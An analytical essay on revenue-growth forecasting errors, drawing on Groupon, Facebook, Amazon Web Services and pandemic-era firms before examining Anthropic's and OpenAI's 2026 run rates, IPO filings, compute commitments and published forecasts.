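The restatement cut reported revenue by more than half, but growth still slowed. Under the old accounting, quarter-on-quarter growth had already fallen from 62.6% in the first quarter to 36.2% in the second, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2011). Renaissance Capital pointed out before the listing that the number of vouchers sold rose by only 1% in the third quarter.

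Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, publishes the assumptions behind his company valuations, so they can be checked later. Damodaran (2011), in *Are you ready to value Groupon?*, noted that revenue over the latest four quarters was $1.29 billion, more than four times the 2010 figure. He judged that growth rate impossible to sustain and projected 50% a year for five years, slowing to about 2% by the tenth year, when revenue would be about $25 billion. He called these assumptions optimistic, but they still gave a value below the offer price. When the shares rose on the first day of trading, Damodaran (2011) calculated what growth would justify a price of $28. In his table, no rate below 60% a year for five years was enough.

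Groupon's revenue levelled off at about $3 billion a year in the mid-2010s and was $967 million in 2021, about a twenty-sixth of the projection. The pandemic and Groupon's move away from selling goods itself explain part of the later decline, but revenue had stopped growing long before.

Most of Groupon's early growth came from opening new markets. The company reported in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2011) that it had expanded from five North American markets in June 2009 to 175 there and 45 countries in September 2011, partly by buying 19 businesses. When a company expands this way, its overall growth can be steep while growth in each market slows. Fortune (2011) found in Groupon's first filing that quarterly subscriber growth in Chicago, its oldest market, had fallen from 81% to 37% within a year. Forecasters could have used Chicago to see what would probably happen in the newer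 markets.

Damodaran had estimated Groupon's potential market from outside the revenue record, a sensible approach given how hard it is to fit an S-curve to early data. He reasoned that almost any consumer business has spare capacity to sell at a discount. The market may well have been that large, but competitors could easily copy the vouchers, and merchants could stop offering them. In August 2012, when revenue over the latest four quarters was $1.965 billion, Damodaran (2012) conceded that he had underestimated how quickly Groupon would lose the advantage of being first. He cut his growth forecast to 25% a year and his forecast of revenue in ten years to $10.3 billion. Actual revenue in 2022 was about $600 million, so even the revised forecast was about 17 times too high.

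A simple extrapolation of the latest quarter would have done better in the short run. Revenue grew by 9.6% in the third quarter of 2011, and three more quarters at that rate would have brought it to $566 million in the second quarter of 2012. Groupon reported $568 million, up 45% on the year before. The close match was partly luck, because by then the company was also selling goods directly and counting their full price as revenue. This mix of sales also complicated the accounts for 2012 as a whole, when revenue grew by 45% but customers' total payments by only 35%, according to Groupon's letter to shareholders.

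Even the latest quarter's revenue was uncertain. Groupon (2012) first reported revenue of $506.5 million for the fourth quarter of 2011 and later lowered it to $492.2 million, which reduced quarter-over-quarter growth from 18% to 14%. In its annual report (*Form 10-K*), the company disclosed a material weakness in how it closed its accounts and said that refunds had risen as it sold more expensive deals.

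### Facebook after its 2012 listing

Damodaran valued Facebook the same way three months after Groupon, and this time his growth forecast was too low. Damodaran (2012) had annual growth rates of 150% for 2010 and 88% for 2011, which he called a "sample of two observations". He projected growth of 40% a year for five years, again slowing to about 2% by the tenth year, because that would roughly repeat Google's path after it went public. The table compares his first forecasts for the two companies with actual results. Groupon's forecast years start in the autumn of 2011, so they match calendar years only approximately. Facebook's ten-year figure assumes that growth slows in equal steps.

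| | Groupon | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Latest annual revenue at the time | $1.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Growth forecast for the first five years | 50% a year | 40% a year |
| Forecast for 2016 | $9.8 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Actual revenue in 2016 | $3.1 billion | $27.6 billion |
| Forecast for 2021 | $25 billion | $43 billion |
| Actual revenue in 2021 | $1.0 billion | $117.9 billion |

Groupon had grown much faster than Facebook in the year before the forecasts, so a forecaster relying on past growth would have wrongly expected Groupon to keep growing faster. Extrapolating Facebook's slowdown would have given a worse forecast than assuming 40% growth. If Facebook's growth rate had kept falling by the same proportion each year as it did from 2010 to 2011, its 2016 revenue would have been $9.6 billion, about a third of the actual figure.

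Forecasts of Facebook's 2012 revenue also moved in the wrong direction at first. On 9 May, shortly before the listing, Facebook disclosed that people were moving to mobile phones, where it showed few advertisements. *The numbers on the Facebook earnings revisions* reports that the banks selling the shares then cut their average forecast of 2012 growth from 36.7% to 30.4%. Morgan Stanley's analyst cut a revenue forecast from more than $5.0 billion to $4.85 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook IPO*. Actual revenue was $5.09 billion, or 37% growth, almost exactly what the banks had expected before the cut. The research firm eMarketer had started too high, predicting more than $6 billion in February, which required growth of over 60%. It lowered this to about $5 billion after two weak quarters, as VentureBeat reported.

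Facebook's year-on-year revenue growth slowed to 32% in the middle of 2012, then rose to 72% in the first quarter of 2014 because of the same shift to mobile that had led the banks to cut their forecasts. The company began placing advertisements among the posts on people's phones, and mobile's share of its advertising revenue went from almost nothing at the start of 2012 to 53% in the last quarter of 2013 and 84% three years later. The banks were right that mobile threatened the old source of revenue, but they had no data on the new one, which barely existed then.

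Some forecasters thought their projections for Facebook already allowed for mobile advertising. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Aswath Damodaran on Facebook's stock price*, Damodaran said mobile advertising was part of the growth of about 40% a year that analysts projected. He wanted evidence of "a new business" before raising forecasts. From 2013 to 2016, Facebook's revenue grew by an average of 53% a year, nearly all of it from advertising.

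Facebook's user growth slowed, as a logistic curve would predict, but growth in its revenue per user did not. Between the end of 2011 and the end of 2017, monthly users rose from 845 million to 2.13 billion, a factor of 2.5. Annual revenue rose by a factor of 11 because Facebook earned more than four times as much from each user.

### Amazon's cloud business

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other firms, opened in 2006. For nine years Amazon reported the unit's sales in a category called "other", so outsiders had to guess its size and growth rate. In August 2010 analysts at the bank UBS estimated its sales at about $500 million for that year and projected $2.54 billion for 2014.

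That forecast assumed growth of 50% a year for four years, which few firms achieve, yet it was still 45% too low. When Amazon first published separate figures in April 2015, they showed revenue of $4.64 billion for 2014. Amazon has never broken out the 2010 figure, so the error can't be divided between the starting level and the growth rate. If 2010 revenue was $500 million, as the forecast assumed, growth averaged 75% a year.

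The newly published accounts gave forecasters a short and confusing record. Revenue fell by 4% from the first quarter of 2014 to the second, after Amazon sharply cut many of its prices at the start of April, following cuts by Google. Amazon's finance chief told analysts that usage was still growing by close to 90% a year, so the fall did not indicate weaker demand, as it would in most businesses. Revenue in the second quarter of 2015 was 81% higher than a year earlier, partly because the price cuts had lowered the 2014 figure. The average growth rate over the two years from the first quarter of 2014 is a better guide.

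The next table starts from revenue of $4.64 billion in 2014 and growth of 49% that year. One projection holds the growth rate constant, and the other shrinks it by a fifth each year.

| Year | Actual growth | Actual revenue ($ billion) | Constant growth | Damped growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 70% | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 2016 | 55% | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 2017 | 43% | 17.5 | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| 2018 | 47% | 25.7 | 23.1 | 12.9 |
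| 2019 | 37% | 35.0 | 34.6 | 14.9 |

The constant-rate forecast was almost exactly right after five years, and the damped forecast was 57% too low. Forecasting competitions suggest that damping is still the better policy for most firms, and nobody could have known from the 2014 figures that Amazon's cloud business was an exception. But some other evidence favoured a high forecast. Companies were spending many times Amazon's cloud revenue on their own computers and data centres, so the business could take over existing spending instead of creating a new market. Customers also tended to move more of their work to Amazon over time, and each new service gave them something else to buy.

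Groupon could also point to a huge potential market. The important difference was probably what customers did after their first purchase. A company that had built its software on Amazon's systems would find leaving expensive, whereas a restaurant could decline to run another Groupon promotion. Forecasters could have learned about this by talking to customers, even when neither firm published cohort figures.

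### Pandemic demand at Zoom, Shopify and Meta

A company can grow more than forecasters expect one year and less the next. Zoom sells subscriptions for video meetings, and its financial year ends in January. The table shows its annual revenue and the forecast its managers published at the start of each year.

| Year to January | Zoom's forecast ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
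| 2020 | | 0.62 | 88% |
| 2021 | 0.905–0.915 | 2.65 | 326% |
| 2022 | 3.76–3.78 | 4.10 | 55% |
| 2023 | 4.53–4.55 | 4.39 | 7% |
| 2024 | 4.435–4.455 | 4.53 | 3% |

Zoom first forecast its revenue for the financial year in March 2020, just before lockdowns moved offices, schools and families online, and actual revenue was almost three times the forecast. In the last quarter, revenue was still growing at 369% year on year, but only because the comparison quarter came before the pandemic. Quarter-on-quarter growth had dropped from 102% in the second quarter to 14% in the last. In October 2020 investors valued the company at about $160 billion, around sixty times its revenue for that financial year.

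Zoom's revenue did not fall back after the lockdowns. In the year to January 2024 it was about seven times as high as in the last year before the pandemic. People who expected video meetings to last were right about the level of demand but wrong about its growth. As with internet traffic in 1996, a single jump in the level looked like a higher growth rate for as long as the measurement period included it. Unlike internet traffic, Zoom's revenue did not then return to its earlier growth rate, probably because most organisations that wanted the product had bought it during the jump.

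Shopify, which provides software for online shops, mistook a temporary jump in online shopping for a permanent one. Its revenue grew by 47% in 2019, 86% in 2020 and 57% in 2021. In July 2022, when the chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that the company would lay off about a tenth of its staff, he explained that he had expected the share of shopping done online to leap ahead permanently by five or even ten years, and had expanded the company to match. He wrote that he "got this wrong", as the share had gone back to roughly where the earlier trend would have put it.

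American figures support his account. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, online sales rose from about 11% of retail sales at the end of 2019 to about 16% in the second quarter of 2020, partly because many shops had closed. By the middle of 2022 they were between 14% and 15%. Before the pandemic the share had been rising by about a percentage point a year, which would have taken it to about 14% by then. If the pandemic had permanently moved online shopping ahead by five years, the share would have been about 19%. Shopify's revenue growth slowed to 21% in 2022.

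Meta, known as Facebook until 2021, had the same experience on a larger scale. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in November 2022 that the surge in online shopping had brought in unusually high advertising revenue. He said many people had predicted that the acceleration would be permanent, and that he had agreed and increased investment significantly. Meta's workforce had grown from about 45,000 at the end of 2019 to about 87,000, and he was cutting more than 11,000 jobs. Revenue grew by 37% in 2021 and fell by 1% in 2022.

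The growth rates of 2021 exaggerated the acceleration. Revenue in the second quarter was 56% higher than a year earlier, when advertisers had cut their budgets. Over the two years from the second quarter of 2019, revenue grew by an average of 31% a year, compared with 28% just before. Someone who averaged growth across the disruption would have seen much less reason to expand.

These explanations come from chief executives announcing layoffs, who had reason to present their mistake as one that many others had made. Zuckerberg also cited a weaker economy, stronger competition and the loss of data for targeting advertisements. Meta had estimated that Apple's new privacy rules for iPhones would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, nearly a tenth of its revenue. It is therefore hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the end of the pandemic.

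Forecasters who extrapolated the 2022 slump would have erred again by predicting too little growth. Meta's revenue grew by 16% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, and Shopify's grew by 26% in each year.

### The limits of chosen cases

Comparing a published forecast with the figures available on its date and the company's later accounts can show which assumption caused the error, such as a constant growth rate for a business that was running out of new cities. A case can also disprove a general rule. Facebook's growth rate rose after falling for two years, so a slowdown in a short record does not always continue.

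Cases cannot show how often each error happens, because a firm that met its forecast rarely becomes a well-known example. This section also deliberately includes examples of both errors, so the rough balance between them does not show that forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high. Only large samples of firms can show how likely each error is, and in those samples most fast growth fades.

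Hindsight makes the causes look more obvious than they were. A restaurant worker who commented on Damodaran's Groupon valuation had never seen a voucher customer return. That objection turned out to be right, and it now looks like a clear warning. But a reader of his Facebook valuation argued just as sensibly that a site with 800 million users had little room left to grow, and doubted that its revenue could increase tenfold, which it did within six years.

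Several causes also act at once in every case, and we can't observe how Meta would have done in the pandemic without Apple's privacy rules. To estimate how often forecasts fail, a researcher would have to collect and score every forecast that a group of analysts made on a given date for all the young firms they covered. Damodaran's two valuations are useful partly because he published them before the outcomes, but two valuations by one forecaster are not a fair sample, and neither are two growth rates.

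## Anthropic and OpenAI revenue in 2026: one record, several growth rates

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and then grew by 47% in the third. Extending its run rate to October 2027 gives $138 billion a year from one choice of starting months and $2.4 trillion from another.

### Recognised revenue

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to list its shares, before it had published third-quarter accounts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculated that quarter's revenue as about $16.9 billion by multiplying fourth-quarter 2024 revenue of $197 million by 86, a ratio given in the filing. Anthropic published the accounts a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 10 November, it added its run rate for the end of October in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

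The table gives recognised revenue. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full year's $4.585 billion minus the first nine months' $2.545 billion, both from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Increase on previous quarter ($ billion) | Sequential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 1.382 | | |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.040 | 0.66 | 48% |
| First, 2026 | 4.731 | 2.69 | 132% |
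| Second, 2026 | 11.555 | 6.82 | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | 16.956 | 5.40 | 47% |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before, for the first time in the record. Its 47% growth was slower than in the previous two quarters but close to the 48% at the end of 2025. If revenue had kept growing at 48% a quarter from then on, it would have reached $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well under half of the actual figure.

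The slowdown is barely visible in year-on-year growth. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and its third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times the year-earlier figure.

Sequential growth has a different weakness here, because most of the third quarter's 47% increase had already happened by the end of July. Anthropic's reported run rate at that point was $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. A full quarter at that rate would have brought in about $16.25 billion, 41% more than the second quarter. Annualising the 47% gives growth of 4.6 times a year, but that rate mostly reflects the rise from spring to July.

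### The run rate and its sources

Anthropic's run rate is 28 days of usage fees times 13, plus a month of subscription fees times 12. Sacra reports that usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%. At that split, the $81 billion run rate at the end of October corresponds to about $4.9 billion of usage fees over four weeks and $1.4 billion of subscription fees in a month.

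Willison had posted the formula in May, quoting Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cited a person familiar with the matter. Investors therefore knew roughly how Anthropic calculated the number, months before the filing gave the first official definition.

The run rates themselves come from sources of uneven quality.

| Date | Run rate ($ billion) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
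| End of 2025 | about 9 | Company announcement |
| Early April 2026 | over 30 | Company announcement |
| May 2026 | over 47 | Company announcement |
| End of July 2026 | 65 | Press reports |
| 30 September 2026 | about 71 | Ehsan's calculation |
| 31 October 2026 | about 81 | Amended filing |

The Next Web noted that the July figure came from an unnamed source and that Anthropic had not published it. Ehsan worked out the September figure.

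The run rates agree fairly well with the accounts for the periods both cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* points out that four times second-quarter revenue is about $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate from May, the middle month of that quarter. Four times third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, which lies between the July and September run rates, as expected.

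### Five windows, five forecasts

From December to July the run rate went from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months. Compounding that growth over a full year gives

(65/9)^(12/7) = 30.

At that pace, revenue would grow 30-fold in a year. The table shows the same calculation for other windows, along with one-year projections from the October run rate of $81 billion.

| Window | Run rate at start and end ($ billion) | Implied growth in a year | Run rate in October 2027 |
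|---|---|---|---|
| December to July | 9 to 65 | 30 times | $2.4 trillion |
| December to October | 9 to 81 | 14 times | $1.1 trillion |
| July to October | 65 to 81 | 2.4 times | $195 billion |
| July to September | 65 to 71 | 1.7 times | $138 billion |
| October alone | 71 to 81 | 4.9 times | $394 billion |

The highest projection, $2.4 trillion, is about 17 times the lowest. A forecaster can rule it out because it is more than three times Amazon's 2024 sales. The other four are harder to rule out on size alone, although the $1.1 trillion projection would still require a larger business than any company has built.

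Growth rates over the short windows are also sensitive to rounding. If the true run rates were within half a billion dollars of the published ones, growth could have been 4.1 to 5.7 times a year in October and 1.6 to 1.9 times a year from July to September.

Anthropic cautions in its filing that holidays can also affect the run rate. The 28 days to 30 September 2026 include Labor Day, an American public holiday on Monday 7 September. The 28 days to 31 July start on Saturday 4 July, so they leave out the Friday on which most American offices closed for Independence Day. The 28 days to 31 October include Columbus Day, but most businesses stay open that day.

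If customers used Claude only on weekdays and all stopped on Labor Day, September's window would have had 19 working days instead of 20, and its run rate without the holiday would have been about $74 billion. Correcting for this would raise growth from July to September from 1.7 to 2.2 times a year and lower October's from 4.9 to 3.0 times. The real effect must be smaller, because many customers are outside the United States and software agents run at weekends. But the holiday could still account for a good part of the gap between the two growth rates.

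Cape Fear Advisors also got two forecasts from one record, $82 billion and $193 billion of revenue for the next year. Both can be reproduced from the third quarter. If its growth of 47% continues for four more quarters, revenue over that year comes to about $193 billion. But growth had fallen from 144% to 47%, about a third of its earlier value. If it keeps falling by the same proportion every quarter, to 15%, 5%, 1.6% and 0.5%, the year's revenue is $82 billion. This is a damped trend with a φ of 0.32, which slows growth much faster than the values of 0.8 or 0.9 that are usual for other series, and φ here is estimated from one pair of growth rates.

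The gap between the two makes a large difference to investors' returns. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that an investor buys at a valuation of $2 trillion and that revenue after the first year grows at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. Over ten years, the investor would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year if next year's revenue is about $193 billion, but 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a US Treasury bond paid, if it is about $82 billion.

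### Why the third quarter was slow

In October, commentators explained the same slowdown in different ways, and Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, wrote the gloomiest account. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, divided the reported quarterly total into months. If July brought in $5.4 billion of the $16.8 billion, August and September together brought in $11.4 billion, so revenue had barely grown since July. Anthropic also did not give investors a run rate for September at a meeting on 14 October, and Blodget took this as a sign that the number was unimpressive.

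The monthly growth estimate is very sensitive to small differences in the quarterly revenue figure. If revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, steady growth from July works out at 3.3% a month, or 48% a year. The figure in the accounts is $16.956 billion, less than 1% higher, which gives 4.3% a month, or 65% a year.

Blodget conceded that August tends to be slow, but thought it was too early in the product's life for such a sharp seasonal dip. He expected growth to pick up again in September, and it probably did. The July and September run rates, converted to monthly revenue with the 79% usage share, imply about $5.5 billion for July and $5.9 billion for September, which leaves $5.6 billion of third-quarter revenue for August. By this rough estimate, the run rate rose by about 1% in August and 8% in September, then 14% in October.

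The record includes only one earlier summer, that of 2025. Second-quarter revenue in 2026 was between 14 and 15 times the 2025 figure, which must therefore have been between about $770 million and $825 million. This puts quarter-on-quarter growth between 96% and 144% in the second quarter of 2025 and between 67% and 79% in the third. Growth slowed in both summers, as it would under a seasonal pattern. In 2025, however, it slowed further in the autumn, to 48%, which a summer lull cannot explain. Two summers in a business that was changing its products every few months are weak evidence for or against a seasonal pattern.

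Anthropic may have lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted to buy. Blodget called this a good problem to have, because it would not affect the long-run growth of AI spending. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times report from the spring in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a pace that could make it 80 times as big. The run rate had just tripled in a quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would multiply it by about 80. A company that had rented computers for tenfold growth would have run short.

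Its spending fits this account. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put Anthropic's purchases of short-term computing at $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic disclosed that such capacity costs significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A firm with spare machines would not have paid the premium. But Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure rose by nearly 80% in the quarter, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose by 47%. Some of that spending went to training new models, so the totals don't show how much capacity customers had.

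**Competition.** Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, blamed the products in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He wrote that people had disliked several releases of Claude Opus, that Claude Fable had a problem with data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He mentioned seasonality only as something others claimed.

Sacra has some supporting evidence. In the week to 18 August, an OpenAI model ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ninth by volume of text processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter cautions that volume does not translate directly into spending. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product.

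Spending by the largest customers may have slowed more than spending by the rest. Sacra reports that the five largest provided about 25% of revenue over nine months and that the rest provided 79% in the third quarter. If the top five were the same firms throughout, their share was about 29% in the first half of the year and 21% in the third quarter. If it was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending grew by roughly 6% from that quarter to the next, while everyone else's grew by more than 60%. These estimates use rounded shares, but they suggest that the slowdown may have come from decisions at a few companies. Forecasters would need to know those companies' plans, which quarterly revenue totals don't show.

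Nolan found in the amended filing that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, so price cuts directly account for about five points of the 97-point fall in sequential growth. Their net effect may have been smaller, since cheaper models may also have encouraged more use.

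**Saturation.** Growth may also slow because most of the likely buyers have already bought. Blodget suggested a version of this in which companies were moderating their AI spending or sending some work to cheaper Chinese models. He thought usage data supported the switch to Chinese models.

Judging by its customer figures, Anthropic's market does not look saturated. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the past year rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Sacra also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue was about 12 or 13 times as high, so roughly 70% of it came from those customers. Most of the growth therefore came from heavier use by existing customers, which can continue for a while without new buyers.

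### What October changed

The run rate rose by 14% in October, after rising by an average of 4.5% a month in August and September. The increase is evidence that demand had not stopped growing for good. Blodget was right that growth had almost stopped, but the slowdown was short. Mowshowitz's forecast was more accurate, as he wrote two weeks before the figure came out that growth was probably picking up again.

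October data are much less useful for telling the other three explanations apart, because all of them lead to faster growth in the autumn. A summer lull would have ended by then, new computing capacity would have let Anthropic serve customers it had been turning away, and improved models would have won back some customers.

The October figure also weakened the lower of Cape Fear Advisors' two forecasts, which has fourth-quarter revenue of about $19.5 billion. If sales stay at October's level, the quarter will bring in about $20.25 billion and the following year about $81 billion, so a forecast of $82 billion requires almost no growth after October. The higher forecast, $193 billion, now looks demanding. Even if the run rate kept rising by 14% a month until September 2027, revenue for the year would be about $185 billion.

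One month is still weak evidence for a forecast. If the whole $10 billion rise in the run rate came from usage fees, customers spent about $770 million more over 28 days. A single client like the one that accidentally spent half a billion dollars in a month would account for about two-thirds of that increase. Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Stricter enforcement could remove that revenue, which at the October run rate would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year, roughly as much as the entire increase from July to September.

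Monthly growth of 14% is also a return to the pace of early summer, when the run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July. In the spring, it grew by more than 40% a month. Anthropic told investors to expect run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. The next figures will be hard to interpret because the 28 days to 31 December include Christmas.

### OpenAI and the problem of partner sales

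OpenAI has published no comparable quarterly accounts, so its 2026 record is thinner. Its run rate was $13 billion in August 2025 and more than $40 billion a year later. Axios attributes the later figure to an internal message from co-founder Greg Brockman. Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion from the combined total that You and Bye give for the start of 2026 leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI, so its run rate roughly doubled in the first eight months of the year.

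OpenAI has two revenue figures for September 2026, $50 billion and $70 billion. The lower one counts only the share OpenAI keeps when a partner sells its models, and the higher one counts what the partner's customers pay. Anthropic also sells through large cloud providers but treats those sales differently. According to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, by the research firm Futurum Group, Anthropic regards itself as the main provider and the cloud companies as distribution channels, whereas OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud. For each $1 a customer spends this way, Anthropic records the whole dollar and OpenAI records about 20 cents. Futurum Group considers both treatments defensible.

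If OpenAI keeps 20 cents on every dollar of partner sales, the two September figures reveal how much it sells this way. Let D be direct sales and P what customers pay partners. Then

D + 0.2P = 50 and D + P = 70,

so P is $25 billion a year and D is $45 billion. The split is only as good as the 20-cent assumption, since the shares vary from partner to partner.

Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. That is 42% more than the $50 billion figure for OpenAI, but almost the same as the $70 billion figure, which is closer to Anthropic's own method. Outsiders can't easily convert Anthropic's figure to OpenAI's method without knowing how much of its revenue comes through cloud partners. Under that method, each 10% of Anthropic's sales made through partners would cut its $81 billion October run rate by about $6.5 billion.

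Mixing the methods can also distort estimates of growth within one company. Suppose OpenAI's $40 billion in August counted only its share of partner sales, which You and Bye say is its practice. Comparing that figure with the $70 billion would give growth of 75% in about a month. The comparable September figure is $50 billion, which gives growth of 25%, still very fast.

### Two explanations of the growth

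You and Bye, writing for Epoch AI in August 2026, added the two companies' run rates together. Anthropic had been overtaking OpenAI, and some of its growth may have come from taking OpenAI's customers. The combined figure removes that effect, though it adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. It rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. The annualized growth rates are 3.1 times for 2024, 4.7 times for 2025 and 7.5 times for 2026 through August.

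They also noticed that growth was probably slowing within 2026. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but then took around four months to double again. They warned against taking these calculations literally, because the dates and amounts of the underlying reports are uncertain.

They offer two explanations for the 2026 growth. The first is a temporary spurt as customers adopted coding agents (AI programs that write and test software on their own), which corresponds to a single S-curve. The second is a series of new thresholds, such as managing large projects or doing office work beyond programming, that each set off another wave of spending. This corresponds to several S-curves in succession.

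Future revenue growth depends largely on whether it comes from better models or from more people using existing ones, which You and Bye call progress and diffusion. Diffusion slows once most potential customers have adopted the models, while progress could continue to open new uses. Models less than six months old earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but that share overstates the growth they caused, because customers tend to move to the newest model whether or not they spend more.

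Even a year of data may not distinguish steady growth from slowing growth. You and Bye sketch a path on which revenue triples in the first year, doubles in the second, grows 50% in the third, and eventually grows at the 20% to 30% a year typical of large technology companies. Starting from $105 billion, both this path and steady tripling reach $315 billion after one year. After three years, the slowing path reaches $945 billion, while steady tripling reaches $2.8 trillion.

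You and Bye argue that current revenue already puts a lower limit on future revenue. If the combined run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if models stop improving at that point, because existing customers would find more uses and new customers would arrive. This is plausible, but it assumes that prices hold up. If the best models stopped improving, rivals would catch up and could charge less. Anthropic was already cutting prices in 2026, while its models were still improving.

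### Commitments that depend on future revenue

Anthropic has signed contracts on the assumption that it will keep growing. In its amended filing of 10 November, it disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, EconoTimes reports. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

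The table compares the $70.7 billion with what revenue would total over the same 12 months if monthly revenue grew at various rates from October's level of about $6.75 billion.

| Growth after October 2026 | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Commitments due as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $81 billion | 87% |
| At the July-to-September pace | $104 billion | 68% |
| At the July-to-October pace | $125 billion | 56% |
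| At October's pace | $185 billion | 38% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. To keep that ratio while paying the $70.7 billion, it would need about $122 billion of revenue over the year. Revenue would just reach that at the July-to-October pace, but not at the July-to-September pace. The company already made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on the cost of short-term computing, though $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations also contributed.

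The company can absorb a bad year, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the payments due over the next 12 months. Its customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. Contracted revenue not yet recognised was $13.8 billion, up from $10.8 billion in June, so the rest of the money for suppliers has to come from usage that customers can reduce.

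The later payments are harder to cover. From October 2027 to the end of 2030 they average about $117 billion a year, more than Anthropic's October run rate. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to cover them, or 2.5 times its October level. At the growth rates from the five windows in the earlier table, it would reach that level between a few months and a little under two years after October 2026, provided that growth does not slow further.

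Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of the commitments as conditional or terminable, for example because a supplier must first raise the money for a data centre. Only about $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027, so these terms could reduce first-year payments only slightly. Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX are more flexible. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could end the agreements if demand fell, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity while Anthropic still needed it to grow.

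## Forecasts of AI revenue compared with what happened

Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are based on revenue forecasts that nobody can check for years. The target dates of several other AI revenue forecasts had passed by December 2026. Most of those forecasts were too low, including some that companies made of their own revenue.

### When Anthropic would overtake OpenAI

Early in 2026, Epoch AI forecast when Anthropic's run rate would pass OpenAI's. It collected public figures, mostly from the press, starting when each company first reported a run rate of $1 billion, and fitted a line to each company's figures on a logarithmic scale. The fits had Anthropic's run rate multiplying by 10 each year (90% interval 8 to 12) and OpenAI's by 3.4 (3.3 to 3.6). The lines crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

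If Anthropic's line starts at A and OpenAI's at O, they meet after t years, where

A · 10ᵗ = O · 3.4ᵗ, and so t = log(O/A)/log(10/3.4).

Epoch AI's crossing point implies that the two trend lines were at about $10 billion and $20 billion at the start of 2026, so they cross at t = 0.64, or late August. This date is sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. A model with that slowdown fitted the data somewhat better, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, and moved the crossing to December.

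In its newsletter, Epoch AI called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. Its intervals covered only the noise in the data, not the chance that the trend would change. One reader replied that Anthropic's revenue would more likely grow three- to fivefold in 2026, and that the company would be lucky to match OpenAI's revenue by the end of the year.

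Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in less than three months. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, while OpenAI's rose from about $21 billion to about $25 billion. If both grew steadily in between, their run rates were equal in mid-March at about $24 billion, a date within Epoch AI's interval but near its early end. The extrapolation was nearly right about OpenAI, whose run rate in August was just over $40 billion. But Anthropic had reached $65 billion by the end of July, about 50% more than the forecast for August. The more cautious forecasts were less accurate. Anthropic's growth had appeared to slow but then sped up, and by May its run rate had passed the top of the reader's range for the whole year.

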